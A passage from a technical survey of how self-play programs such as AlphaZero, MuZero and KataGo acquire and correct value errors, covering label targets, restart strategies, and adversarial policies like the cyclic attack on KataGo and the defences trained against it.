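Even if the hypothesis is correct, it does not cover an error that always favours the same player, such as overrating Black in every position with a certain ringed group. That error makes White's values too low, and negating them gives values for Black that are too high, so the errors do not cancel.

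Connect Four games last at most 42 moves and 7-by-7 Hex games at most 49, so correct values only have to propagate back a short way from the end of the game. In 19-by-19 Go, the fate of a group may not be settled for hundreds of moves. Average accuracy over random positions can also be high while the values of a few rare positions remain badly wrong. Boige and colleagues showed that one-step labels can produce more accurate values overall, but they did not track whether individual errors persisted.

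### Labels from simulated and old games

Search produces many lines that never appear in the actual game. Borges and Oliveira (2021), in *Combining Off and On-Policy Training in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used some of these lines to train MuZero. After each search, they followed the most-visited moves, replayed that line to obtain the real rewards, and calculated value labels along it.

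The labels become less reliable deeper in a simulated line because the search visits those positions fewer times. Borges and Oliveira therefore combined the simulated lines with data from real games. In tests on three environments, agents trained on the right combinations learned faster and earned higher rewards than standard MuZero.

Old games have a different problem, because their labels reflect how earlier versions of the program played. Outside board games, MuZero usually adds up the rewards from the next $k$ steps and then uses a value estimate:

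$$y_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_{t+k-1}+\gamma^k V(s_{t+k})$$

The value target combines recorded rewards with an estimated value, so it can preserve an old version's mistakes. If an old version missed the ball in a video game, the lost reward stays in the target even after the program has learned to catch it. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that this slowed learning when the program had little data. Their program, EfficientZero, still starts from the recorded rewards but uses its learned model of the game to correct the value estimate.

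EfficientZero reached 194.3% of average human performance on a set of Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play. Ye and colleagues changed how the program learned its model and predicted rewards as well as its value targets, so the score does not measure the benefit of better value targets alone.

Old data can also slow the correction of an error in board games. Suppose Black has just learned a refutation and now wins every game from position X, but 80% of the stored games from X are older losses. The average label for Black is 0.2 × (+1) + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. The value network keeps learning that Black is losing until newer games replace the old ones. Searching the stored positions again could correct the labels sooner if the search finds the refutation.

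### Mixed labels

A program can also combine game results with search values. Solinas, Haluška and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Embedding Tree Search*, do this in one-player tasks with hidden information. They calculate each label backwards from the next one:

$$z_t^{\lambda}=r_t+\gamma\left[(1-\lambda)\,\bar v_{t+1}+\lambda z_{t+1}^{\lambda}\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $\bar v_{t+1}$ is the search value one step later. At $\lambda=0$ the label depends on the next search value, and at $\lambda=1$ it depends only on the rewards in a complete episode. In a board game, the value would also change sign when the turn passes to the other player.

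Suppose $\lambda=0.95$, there is no discount, and the game ends 60 moves later. The final result has a weight of about 5% in the label, and search values make up the rest. This protects the label from a late blunder. But if the search makes the same misjudgment throughout the game, 95% of the label contains that error, and the final result can do little to correct it. Near the end of the game the result has much more weight, so the correction can start there and spread backwards.

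Solinas and colleagues compared complete planning programs but did not compare this label with others. Borges and Oliveira describe an earlier mixture of full-episode returns and one-step labels in two other learning methods. The mixture improved learning and stability in one method but made training worse in four of five Atari games with the other. Whether a mixture helps therefore depends on the method and the game, and it cannot give the right value when both of its parts are wrong.

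### Exact labels

Exact solvers can provide labels that do not depend on the program's play. In chess, self-play games often reach positions that a tablebase covers. A training program could use the tablebase values as targets for those positions and use the first such value as the game's result for all earlier positions.

Suppose White reaches a won endgame at move 60 but plays it badly and draws. The usual method labels every position in the game 0. With tablebase labels, the position at move 60 and all earlier positions are labeled +1 for White. Positions after White's mistake are labeled 0, which is correct.

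Exact tablebase labels would remove false confirmation in the endgames that the tablebase covers, but the labels for earlier positions could still be wrong. If White reached a won endgame only because Black blundered at move 40, the positions before that blunder would also be labeled as wins for White. Exact labels cannot help with positions that never appear in training, and the network may still be unable to fit the exact labels it is given.

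The solver that Husna and Müller used could label late Go endgames in the same way, but it could not label a misjudged ring of stones in the middle of a 19-by-19 game.

### Changing which moves the search prefers

Search also affects values indirectly, through the moves it chooses. In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) changed those choices during self-play, then tested whether the network kept the new behaviour after they removed the change.

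The experiments used 19-by-19 Go and 9-by-9 Gomoku, in which five stones in a row win. A simple rule-based program identified urgent moves, such as blocking an opponent's five in Gomoku or saving a Go group with one liberty left. In one version of training, the search considered only urgent moves whenever any existed. A second version raised the prior probabilities of urgent moves but kept every legal move available. A third used normal training.

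In each of three repetitions, all three programs started from the same untrained network. The rules affected only the first move of the search. They did not adjust the network's inputs, its value output, the rewards or the training loss. After 40 rounds, Li and colleagues tested how often each program found a necessary defensive move in a 32-visit search without the rules.

| Training | Correct defence in Gomoku | Correct defence in Go |
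|---|---|---|
| Normal search | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Higher priors for urgent moves | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Only urgent moves allowed | 26.3% | 33.8% |

The networks had clearly learned some of the behaviour that the rules imposed. Raising the priors of urgent moves worked about as well as removing all other moves, so the programs could learn the urgent moves without a ban on the alternatives.

Most of the skill still depended on the rules that restricted the search. When Li and colleagues applied the restriction again during the test, the programs trained with it found a correct defence nearly 100% of the time. The learned behaviour also transferred poorly to new shapes. In one Gomoku run, the program trained with the restriction solved 47 of 271 problems similar to those in its training, while the normal program solved none. On 1,500 problems with unfamiliar patterns, the restricted program solved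 67 and the normal program solved 48.

These programs were weak, and the Go networks trained on only about 1,300 games, so the percentages are weak evidence about a program as strong as KataGo. But the experiment gives direct evidence that a preference introduced into the search can become part of the network. A tendency to overlook a move could plausibly enter the network in the same way, although Li and colleagues tested only helpful preferences.

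They also measured moves rather than value errors. Their rules changed both the policy targets and the positions that arose later in the games, and either change could have taught the network to defend. To separate these effects, they propose training four networks, one for each combination of positions (from normal or guided games) and policy targets (from normal or guided searches).

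## Experiments that change which positions self-play visits

In Li and colleagues' experiments, new positions were a side effect of guiding the search. Other experiments change the positions deliberately, by starting games away from the usual opening position or steering them into positions that self-play would otherwise avoid. They still use the game result as the value label. If an error persists because of missing data, these changes should correct it.

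### Chess puzzles as starting positions

The most direct test used chess positions already known to confuse strong programs. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) collected two small sets of these puzzles. The Challenge set contains puzzles that take several moves to solve. The Penrose set consists largely of fortresses, in which one side has far fewer pieces but can hold a draw, and includes a well-known position associated with the physicist Roger Penrose.

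An AlphaZero network from a short training run solved few of the puzzles, even with a million visits per position. Zahavy and colleagues then let training games start from the puzzle positions, without giving the program any solutions. In the table, each row after the second adds one more change.

| Training | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AlphaZero | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Games can start from the puzzles | 76.47% | 96.23% |
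| Games can also start partway through a solution | 88.23% | 96.23% |
| More random choice of moves | 94.11% | 96.23% |
| Varied counter for the fifty-move draw rule | 94.11% | 100% |

Training from the puzzles also improved the values. In the original Penrose position, White draws by moving the king to a neighbouring white square and loses with any other move. The ordinary network predicted a win for White, and its search predicted a loss. After the training, both the network and the search gave the correct value for every move.

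As with the random starts in tic-tac-toe, changing only the starting positions removed most of the errors, which is strong evidence that missing data caused them. But the program was tested on the same positions it had trained on. When Zahavy and colleagues held back part of the Penrose set, the program solved 88.24% of the unseen puzzles. When they trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on another, the figure was 11.76%.

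Fortresses may also be unusually easy to correct. The stronger side can't make progress, so if the defender avoids a few bad moves, the game tends to end in a draw, which corrects the value. The group of 13 stones is harder, because extra games from that position keep giving the wrong result until Black finds the long capture.

Someone also had to find the puzzles first. A training program needs a way to choose useful starting positions by itself.

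### An archive of earlier positions

Go-Exploit, the method that Trudeau and Bowling introduced, chooses them at random from a store of earlier positions:

1. The archive begins with only the opening position of the game.
2. Before each game, the program chooses the opening position with probability $\lambda$. Otherwise it draws a position from the archive, with every stored copy equally likely.
3. It plays from there with the usual search, choosing the first few moves at random in proportion to visits.
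4. It trains on the positions and the final result as AlphaZero does.
5. It adds new positions to the archive, which either keeps everything or discards some positions to make room.

In the best settings, $\lambda$ was at most 0.1, so at least nine games in ten started from the archive.

One version stores the positions that occurred in games. Another stores every unfinished position that the search examined during full games from the opening. The second version could help with a position that Black wrongly avoids. Black's search must examine the position before rejecting it, so the position enters the archive and a later game can start there. If Black then finds the refutation, the result corrects the network. Trudeau and Bowling did not test this case, but this prediction follows from how they fill the archive.

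The experiments compared four versions of Go-Exploit with AlphaZero in Connect Four, using 100 visits per move, and in 9-by-9 Go, using 400. Each program was trained 30 times. By the end of training, the Go-Exploit versions scored 59% to 64% against AlphaZero in Connect Four and 64% to 67% in Go. A third of the way through training, they had scored 75% to 80% in Go.

Part of the advantage probably comes from more independent value labels. A game that starts halfway through is shorter, so the same number of training positions comes from more games. In 9-by-9 Go, AlphaZero finished about 75 games per learning step and Go-Exploit more than 147. In Connect Four, AlphaZero finished 147 and Go-Exploit more than 323. Go-Exploit also visited more distinct positions late in the game, though fewer near the opening.

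Trudeau and Bowling then measured the average squared difference between the network's value and the final result, using new games from the opening position.

| Positions tested | AlphaZero | Go-Exploit versions |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, played in games | 0.196 | 0.151–0.170 |
| Connect Four, seen in search | 0.161 | 0.108–0.136 |
| 9-by-9 Go, played in games | 0.293 | 0.214–0.241 |
| 9-by-9 Go, seen in search | 0.244 | 0.165–0.179 |

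Go-Exploit predicted results better even on games from the opening position, which made up a small part of its training. However, each program played its own test games. The squared difference includes the variance of the results, so a program with more predictable games gets a lower figure even if its estimates are no better. The test also can't detect false confirmation, because it relies on self-play results. The comparison did not use the perfect values that exist for Connect Four, which would have settled the question for that game.

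Much of Go-Exploit's benefit was faster learning. In Go, AlphaZero eventually reached about the same win rate as Go-Exploit against a fixed reference program. In Connect Four, AlphaZero could also match Go-Exploit with different settings, but it took longer. Go-Exploit also learned faster in Connect Four than AlphaZero did with KataGo's method of varying the starting positions.

Random selection finds rare errors slowly. Over 900 learning steps in Go, Go-Exploit played at least 132,000 games, of which about 119,000 started from the archive. If one archive position in a million contained a particular error, the chance that any of these games started from such a position would be a little over one in ten.

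### Restarting where the result was a surprise

Once a program plays well, most of its archive consists of positions it already understands. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, therefore choose starting positions by how much the search disagreed with the result. They call this disagreement regret. In a game with result $z$ and final position $s_T$, let $V_i$ be the search's value for the move it chose in position $s_i$. Regret is the average squared gap between these values and the result, from a given position to the last move of the game:

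$$\mathcal{R}(s_t)=\frac{(V_t-z)^2+(V_{t+1}-z)^2+\dots+(V_{T-1}-z)^2}{T-t}$$

Suppose Black loses a game, so $z=-1$, and the search gave these values for the last four moves, all from Black's point of view:

| | Four moves left | Three left | Two left | One left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search value | +0.8 | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Squared difference from −1 | 3.24 | 2.56 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Regret | 1.61 | 1.07 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

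The first regret is the average of all four squared differences, the second is the average of the last three, and so on. The program would prioritize restarting with four moves left, where its evaluation still strongly favored Black.

Positions that appear only in the search tree have no game result, so the program can't calculate their regret. Tsai and colleagues add two outputs to the network, one that estimates regret and one that ranks positions. The ranking output gives each position a score $u_s$, which becomes a probability $\rho(s)$, and training reduces

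$$-\log\sum_s \rho(s)\,e^{\mathcal{R}(s)}, \qquad \rho(s)=\frac{e^{u_s}}{\sum_{s'}e^{u_{s'}}}$$

This loss is lowest when all the probability goes to the position with the highest regret. Exact regret values are difficult to predict because most are near zero and the high ones change as the program learns. A version that relied on the estimates alone played worse in all three games that Tsai and colleagues tested.

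The complete method, RGSC, works as follows:

1. Half of the games start from the opening position and half from a buffer of up to 100 positions.
2. The ranking output scores every position in the game and in its search trees, and the program selects the one with the highest score.
3. The selected position goes into the buffer with its calculated or estimated regret. If the buffer is full, it has to displace the position with the lowest regret.
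4. The program draws starting positions with probability proportional to the tenth power of their regret, so doubling the regret makes a position 1,024 times as likely.
5. After replaying a position, the program sets its stored regret to the average of the old value and the new one.

Tsai and colleagues compared RGSC with AlphaZero and a version of Go-Exploit that stores positions from games. All three used small networks, 200 visits per move and the same number of training positions. The last three columns show win rates against KataGo in Go, a conventional search program in Othello, and MoHex in Hex.

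| Game | RGSC's Elo lead over AlphaZero | RGSC's Elo lead over Go-Exploit | AlphaZero | Go-Exploit | RGSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-by-9 Go | 76 | 96 | 45.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| 10-by-10 Othello | 70 | 50 | 51.7% | 52.9% | 57.8% |
| 11-by-11 Hex | 84 | 122 | 83.6% | 89.2% | 91.1% |

RGSC did best on both measures. Go-Exploit's final Elo rating was below AlphaZero's in Go and Hex, but it did better than AlphaZero against the outside programs. Tsai and colleagues calculated Elo from games against an earlier AlphaZero network. Games against such a closely related network may not have exposed the weaknesses that Go-Exploit had corrected, although some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

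A second experiment is more relevant to locked-in errors. Tsai and colleagues took a larger 9-by-9 Go network that had already trained for about 1,060 GPU hours and trained it for 40 more rounds with each method. The original network won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network with the same number of blocks. Ordinary AlphaZero training ended at 70.2% and Go-Exploit at 69.2%, both changes within the margin of error. RGSC reached 78.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points.

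So RGSC corrected weaknesses that the same amount of further ordinary training left in place. But the experiment used a single starting network, and we can't tell from a win rate which value errors disappeared or whether much longer ordinary training would also have removed them.

One position from the smaller Go run shows the kind of error that RGSC can correct. White could win only by creating a seki, a standoff in which whoever plays first inside the shared area loses stones. White's win rate from this position against an AlphaZero opponent rose from 47% to more than 90% within a few rounds. It also rose from 47% to 85% in another position with the same pattern, which suggests that the program had learned more than a single sequence of moves.

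Too much repetition caused problems. When 90% of games started from the buffer, training on Hex became unstable towards the end.

### Surprises that are not errors, and errors that are not surprises

Tsai and colleagues report that the average regret of positions fell between entering and leaving the buffer, from 0.655 to 0.296 in Go, from 0.828 to 0.638 in Othello and from 0.848 to 0.657 in Hex. They interpret this as the program correcting its mistakes, but some of the fall would happen without any learning.

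Suppose the network correctly rates a position at +0.8, because Black wins from it nine times in ten. If the search value stays at +0.8 until the end, a win gives a regret of 0.04 and a loss gives 3.24. The position enters the buffer after a loss, but the average regret over many games is only 0.36, so the regret will probably fall on the next replay even though the network had no error to correct. The rising win rates in the seki positions are better evidence of learning than a fall in regret.

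The formula has the opposite problem with false confirmation. In the 13-stone position, the search gives White about +0.96 and White nearly always wins, so the regret is around 0.0016 and RGSC treats the position as one the program has mastered.

A lucky game can change that. Suppose Black finds the capture once and the position enters the buffer with a regret of 2, while the other 99 positions have the Go average of 0.655. The program would then choose the 13-stone position for 99.9% of its restarts. If Black misses the capture in the next replay, the position's stored regret falls to about 1 and its share of restarts to 41%. After a second miss, they fall to about 0.5 and 0.07%.

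If Black finds the capture in only 2% of games, both replays will fail about 96% of the time, and the program will practically stop returning to the position. RGSC is therefore more useful for refutations that the program already finds fairly often, as in the seki example, where it was winning almost half of its games. These calculations use the published settings but an invented position. Tsai and colleagues point out that the same position can have a different regret in different games, but they do not discuss errors that both players share.

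### Restarting where search corrected the network

A program can also look for errors without waiting for the result, by checking where the search changed the network's evaluation. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* describes a program that uses this signal. About half of its games start with up to eight random moves, and the rest start from an archive. The archive accepts a position only if

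- the source game lasted at least 15 more moves, counting each player's moves separately;
- the search value was between −0.8 and +0.8;
- two or three moves together received 85% of the visits.

The new game then plays one of the promising moves that earlier games from that position did not try. The program makes 30% of its archive selections uniformly. For the rest, it gives each position a weight of

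$$w(s)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\left|v_{\text{search}}(s)-v(s)\right|}$$

The square root keeps a few extreme positions from being chosen too often. A position with ten times as large a gap between search and network is only about three times as likely to be chosen.

This rule would not select the 13-stone position. The search and the network both rate it at about −0.96 for Black, so the gap between them is close to zero, and the value is also outside the permitted range. Even if the position were in the archive, the key move would have too few visits to count as a promising alternative. The rule is designed to find unsettled choices, and it excludes errors the program is confident about.

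After 2.5 days of training on eight GPUs, the finished program reached an estimated 3,251 Elo with 100,000 visits per move. But the study reports no comparison of training with and without restarts, so this rating is not evidence that restarts helped.

The study also did not isolate the effect of its rule for choosing training data, which draws 70% of training positions with a preference for those where the search changed the policy most. It did test using each position four, 6.25 and eight times. All three gave similar strength in runs of about 90 minutes, and the final program used four to keep its data fresh.

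Attempts to allocate search more selectively mostly failed. One trained the network to predict which positions needed deeper search. Its policy targets matched those of a very deep search more closely with about the same amount of computation, but the resulting programs were roughly 60 to 100 Elo weaker, possibly because the network learned little new from the smaller searches. Another attempt stopped a search early when more visits seemed unnecessary. It skipped about 14% of the visits without a measurable change in strength, but made training only about 3% faster.

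### An error made worse by leaving positions out

The chess study's clearest lesson about missing positions came from an early design that failed. It left the last part of long games out of the main training data and searched those moves less deeply, so that long, noisy endings would not dominate the data.

As a result, the program had little practice in winning endgames. It often reached the limit on game length before finishing a won game. Such games had no result to use as a label, so the program labeled the whole game with the value from a shallow search. These unreliable labels made its play worse, which led to more unfinished games.

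At the worst point, 27% to 32% of games reached the limit, and those games supplied the labels for 36% to 38% of the positions added to the training data. Replacing the old data did not necessarily end the problem, because the network producing the new games had already learned from the old data.

The program recovered after its developer restored full search and training in the endgame and used a deeper search to label unfinished games. Other settings, including those for resignation and game length, changed at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the restored positions. The case still shows how a gap in the data and a bootstrapped label can reinforce each other. Missing endgames produced bad labels, which then affected positions from every stage of the game.

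### Searching for positions the opponent misjudges

Restarts change where a game begins. Search-contempt, which Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, introduced for chess, changes where it goes. The search assumes that the opponent thinks much less deeply than the player whose turn it is:

1. For the player's own moves in the search tree, it uses AlphaZero's normal formula.
2. For the opponent's moves, it also uses the normal formula at first, until a position has received a fixed number of visits, such as five.
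3. From then on, it freezes the opponent's visit shares and picks replies at random in those proportions, even if one reply turns out to be much better for the opponent.

Suppose White is considering a pawn move. After five visits, four have gone to a quiet reply that leaves White at +0.3, and one to a refutation that leaves White at −0.8. A normal search would shift its visits to the refutation, and White's value would fall towards −0.8. With the shares frozen, it stays near

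$$0.8\times 0.3+0.2\times(-0.8)=+0.08$$

If White's safest alternative is worth 0, White now plays the pawn move. On its own turn, Black searches normally instead of being limited to five visits, so it can find the refutation. White then loses, and the game result corrects the value of a position that ordinary self-play would have avoided.

In a self-play game that Joshi describes, White could have kept the position level by moving a rook to d1, but search-contempt selected a pawn push to d6. The network valued the new position at 0.004, roughly even, although its actual value was about −0.82 for White. The network's value fell to −0.34 only after the game had gone one move further.

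In a 100-game match with 1,000 visits per move, Joshi compared two ways of producing varied training games. The program using search-contempt won 37 games, drew 46 and lost 17 against one that used normal search and chose its moves more randomly, a lead of about 70 Elo (95% range roughly 20 to 120). Search-contempt can therefore add variety while weakening play less than more random move choice does.

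Joshi did not train a network on these games, so the claim that such training would need far fewer games is a prediction. The experiments also don't show whether any value errors would disappear.

The method also depends on the deeper search being right. It can find a position that looks good after five visits and bad after 1,000, but it does not favor a position whose refutation the search still misses after 1,000 visits. It would therefore probably overlook the 13-stone capture. Joshi likewise describes the target as positions that a small search misjudges and a larger one judges correctly. Joshi also suggests that search-contempt could make programs less vulnerable to opponents trained to exploit them, but does not test this.

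### A team of different players

The methods so far have copies of the same player on both sides. Zahavy and colleagues also trained a team of ten AlphaZero players that share most of one network. An additional input tells the network which player it is controlling. The first player tries only to win. For each of the others, the reward is

$$r=(1-\lambda)\,r_d+\lambda\,r_e$$

where $r_e$ is the game result and $r_d$ is a bonus for placing pieces differently from the most similar teammate. Here $\lambda$ sets the weight on winning. The bonus falls to zero once the two players differ by a chosen amount, which keeps them from giving up too much strength in order to be different. The players also face one another in training, so a player meets positions that a copy of itself might not have produced.

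The team played the same total number of training games as a single AlphaZero program, yet its best player was about 30 Elo stronger than AlphaZero. The team was 50 Elo stronger when each player searched the position and a fixed rule chose one player's move. Choosing the player with the highest value would favour overestimates, so the usual rule chose the player with the lowest value within a small margin of the highest. The team also solved more puzzles than AlphaZero across five sets, this time without training on any of them.

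Different players may help by producing more varied training games, and during a match one player may see what another misses. The best single player improved, which suggests that the training games helped, since its improvement does not depend on combining several searches. Zahavy and colleagues did not measure how much the value errors changed.

The players agreed more on moves when they searched deeper. Across 3,233 opening positions, the team chose an average of 2.45 different moves with 400 visits, the number used in training, but only 1.65 with 100,000 visits. The players may have been converging on the best moves or on a shared mistake. The bonus depends on where the pieces stand, so it encourages unfamiliar positions whether or not they expose an error in another player's evaluation.

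## Opponents trained to find uncorrected errors

Other researchers freeze the trained program so that it stops learning, then train an adversary that is rewarded only for beating it, whereas Zahavy and colleagues rewarded players for differing from one another. Because the frozen program always follows the same policy, the adversary faces a one-player problem and can repeat any winning plan it finds. Its wins point to errors that self-play did not correct.

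*Approximate exploitability* measures this with the idea of a best response, the strategy that gets the highest possible average result against a given policy. Call the program's policy $\pi_1$ when it moves first and $\pi_2$ when it moves second. If $b_1$ is the best response to $\pi_2$ and $b_2$ is the best response to $\pi_1$, then

$$\text{exploitability}=\tfrac12\left[u_1(b_1,\pi_2)+u_2(\pi_1,b_2)\right]$$

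where $u_i$ is the average result for player $i$. Perfect play has an exploitability of zero. If an adversary wins 97% of its games with each colour, its average result is 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, so the program's exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. It could be higher, because a trained adversary may miss an even better strategy. In seven small games that allow an exact calculation, the paper's adversary found between 94.9% and 99.9% of the true exploitability of fairly strong players. In Go nobody can calculate the best response, so every figure is a lower bound.

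The adversary learns through a modified version of AlphaZero's own loop. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe the changes:

- The adversary plays against the frozen program instead of a copy of itself, and it trains only on its own moves.
- In the adversary's search, the program's policy network chooses the program's replies. This requires access to the network's outputs but not to its parameters.
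- The adversary starts from random parameters and first meets early versions of the program that play without search. When it wins often enough, it moves on to later versions, and then to versions that search more.

The adversary has its own network, unlike a copy in self-play. In the 13-stone position, it could therefore learn from one lucky capture, and the program would leave the group undefended again in the next game.

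The adversary's value network learns to predict the result against this particular program, and its prediction may be far from the position's true value. It can rate a lost position highly if the program reliably misplays it. A win therefore proves that the program made a mistake, but to find a value error, researchers also have to check the program's own evaluations during the game.

An adversary's wins can't show how common an error is, because the adversary may win every game with one trick that almost never comes up in ordinary play. The wins also can't show which part of the training caused the error, because the adversary plays only against the finished network.

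### A pass that loses

The 2020 version of *Approximate exploitability* describes a case in which the network and the search make the same mistake. The adversary, playing against an AlphaZero agent on a small Go board, reaches a position where the agent loses if it passes. The agent's network predicts a certain win. More search lowers the agent's value estimate, in one instance to 0.23, but the agent still passes.

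On a scale from −1 to +1, the search would return a value of 0.23 if about 38% of its visits reached the loss and the rest ended in positions that the network still rated as certain wins. So the search may have visited the refutation many times without giving it enough weight.

Even if the search gives the pass a low value, the agent will still pass unless the search finds a move that looks better. As an invented example, take a prior of 99% for the pass and 0.1% for a saving move. With the search settings used earlier, the pass has a selection score of about 0.27 after 800 visits, and the saving move about 0.03. If the value of the pass stays at 0.23, the saving move gets its first visit only after about 45,000 visits. A low prior could have kept the agent passing in this way.

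Self-play may have failed to correct the error because such positions were rare, or because the agent's copy also failed to punish the pass. The adversary's wins don't show which explanation is correct.

Wang and colleagues found a larger version of the same weakness in KataGo. Their first adversary secured one corner of the board and left scattered stones in the much larger area KataGo controlled. Playing without search, KataGo treated those stones as dead and passed. The adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which KataGo had trained on, the stones counted as alive, so KataGo got no points for most of its area and lost.

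This adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Training it took 20.4 GPU-days (days of running one graphics processor), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. When KataGo searched with only eight visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. It rose to 88% when the adversary simulated KataGo's whole search instead of just its policy network. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games. The rule prevented the losing pass without changing the network, so whatever misjudgment led to that pass remained.

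### A stronger program that was easier to exploit

The 2022 version of *Approximate exploitability* compares two AlphaZero agents for Go, one trained with the game's outcome as its value target and the other with a bootstrapped target based on the network's own estimate 25 steps later.

The agent trained on outcomes won only 23.25% of its games against the agent trained with a bootstrapped target, a deficit of 207 Elo. But adversaries found the bootstrapped agent's weaknesses more easily, beating it in about 40% of games and the outcome-trained agent in about 20%.

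This suggests that bootstrapping can improve ordinary play while leaving more exploitable errors. The evidence is not strong, because the comparison involves one agent of each kind and the percentages depend heavily on how well the adversary learns. When the adversary started against an agent with a single visit and worked up to 800 visits, its win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the plotted results as 90% against an agent without search and 65% against one with 800 visits. A better adversary might have narrowed or reversed the gap between the two value targets.

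### The cyclic attack on KataGo

After blocking the premature pass, Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the protected version of KataGo. It discovered the cyclic attack:

1. The adversary builds a small group in an area where KataGo is strong.
2. KataGo surrounds that group with a chain of stones that closes into a ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills its liberties.
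4. KataGo plays elsewhere, although it could save the ring by capturing the small group inside.
5. The adversary fills the last liberty and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

The table gives the adversary's results with 600 visits per move. "Protected" means that KataGo used the rule against early passing.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
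|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| Protected | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unprotected | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unprotected | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Unprotected | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Increasing its search to ten million visits, more than 2,000 times as many, lowered the adversary's win rate from 97.3% to 72%, though with only 50 games the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. More search therefore reduces the error, but it is too slow to be a practical defence, since a single move at ten million visits takes more than an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

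The adversary isn't simply a stronger player, since it loses to human amateurs. It has learned to take advantage of one opponent's mistakes.

KataGo's evaluations show that these are value errors as well as bad moves. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo predicts a win with more than 99% confidence, or a value above +0.98. This prediction often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Over many games, KataGo with 4,096 visits predicted the result much less accurately than in self-play until about 40 to 50 moves from the end. In one game, its prediction fluctuated wildly between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a loss.

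The adversary's predictions changed more slowly and were less extreme. Its network has about 1 million parameters, compared with KataGo's 47 million, so even a small network can learn that these games go badly for KataGo. But the adversary only had to predict its own games against one program, which is much easier than correctly judging every ring on a Go board.

The adversary that beat KataGo's final network was also effective against the policy network from about a quarter of the way through training, so the remaining three quarters did not correct the error enough to stop the attack. But the same adversary did poorly against a much earlier version, and an adversary trained against that version did poorly against later ones. Training evidently changed which errors an adversary could exploit.

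Other Go programs have the same weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs that also learned from self-play, even though it hadn't trained against either. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games, and he also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. So the attack doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves that happens to confuse one network.

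### Training on positions from the attack

Once researchers have found an error, they can train the network on positions that cause it. KataGo's developer did this by starting a small share of self-play games from cyclic positions. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a KataGo network from May 2023 that used only 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then kept training the adversary against networks that had learned from these positions. The adversary's win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits, and it won 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

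Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated the test on KataGo networks with more of this training and tried two other defences. The table lists the main results, including those for the May 2023 network. The adversaries again used 600 visits. The compute column gives the adversary's training compute, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the defended program's.

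| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits | Adversary's compute | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
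| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The defence worked well against attacks that KataGo had already trained on. In February 2024, its developer added positions from two of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries to the training data. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary, which had won 91% of games at 512 visits, won none of 200.

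But a new cyclic adversary beat the May 2024 network after another 293 GPU-days of training. That is less than 1% of the compute used to train the network, although the adversary started from an earlier one that could already attack rings. The new ring was larger and more oblong than the original.

The training probably left fewer ways to attack. One adversary trained against the December 2023 network nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, which Tseng and colleagues take as a sign that only a narrow range of shapes still worked. The win rates in the table don't show how much the range narrowed, because the adversary in each row has a different training history.

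The newest network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. They did not test the stronger, larger networks that KataGo began releasing that month, so their results are not direct evidence about the networks players use in 2026.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer relied on people to notice new attacks and supply positions. Tseng and colleagues automated the process. They started with the original KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary, then alternated two steps. In the defence step, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and 82% against itself. In the attack step, the adversary trained against the improved program.

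In each defence step, the program quickly learned to beat its latest adversary more than 95% of the time with 256 visits. It could also still beat earlier adversaries, probably because all the earlier defence games stayed in its training data. But the adversary trained in the ninth round still won 42% of its games when the program used 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary outside this contest. They started it from an early adversary that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack, and gave it no access to the intermediate versions of the program. It found a new cyclic attack and won 81% of games when the program searched with 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had given the program some protection when it searched enough.

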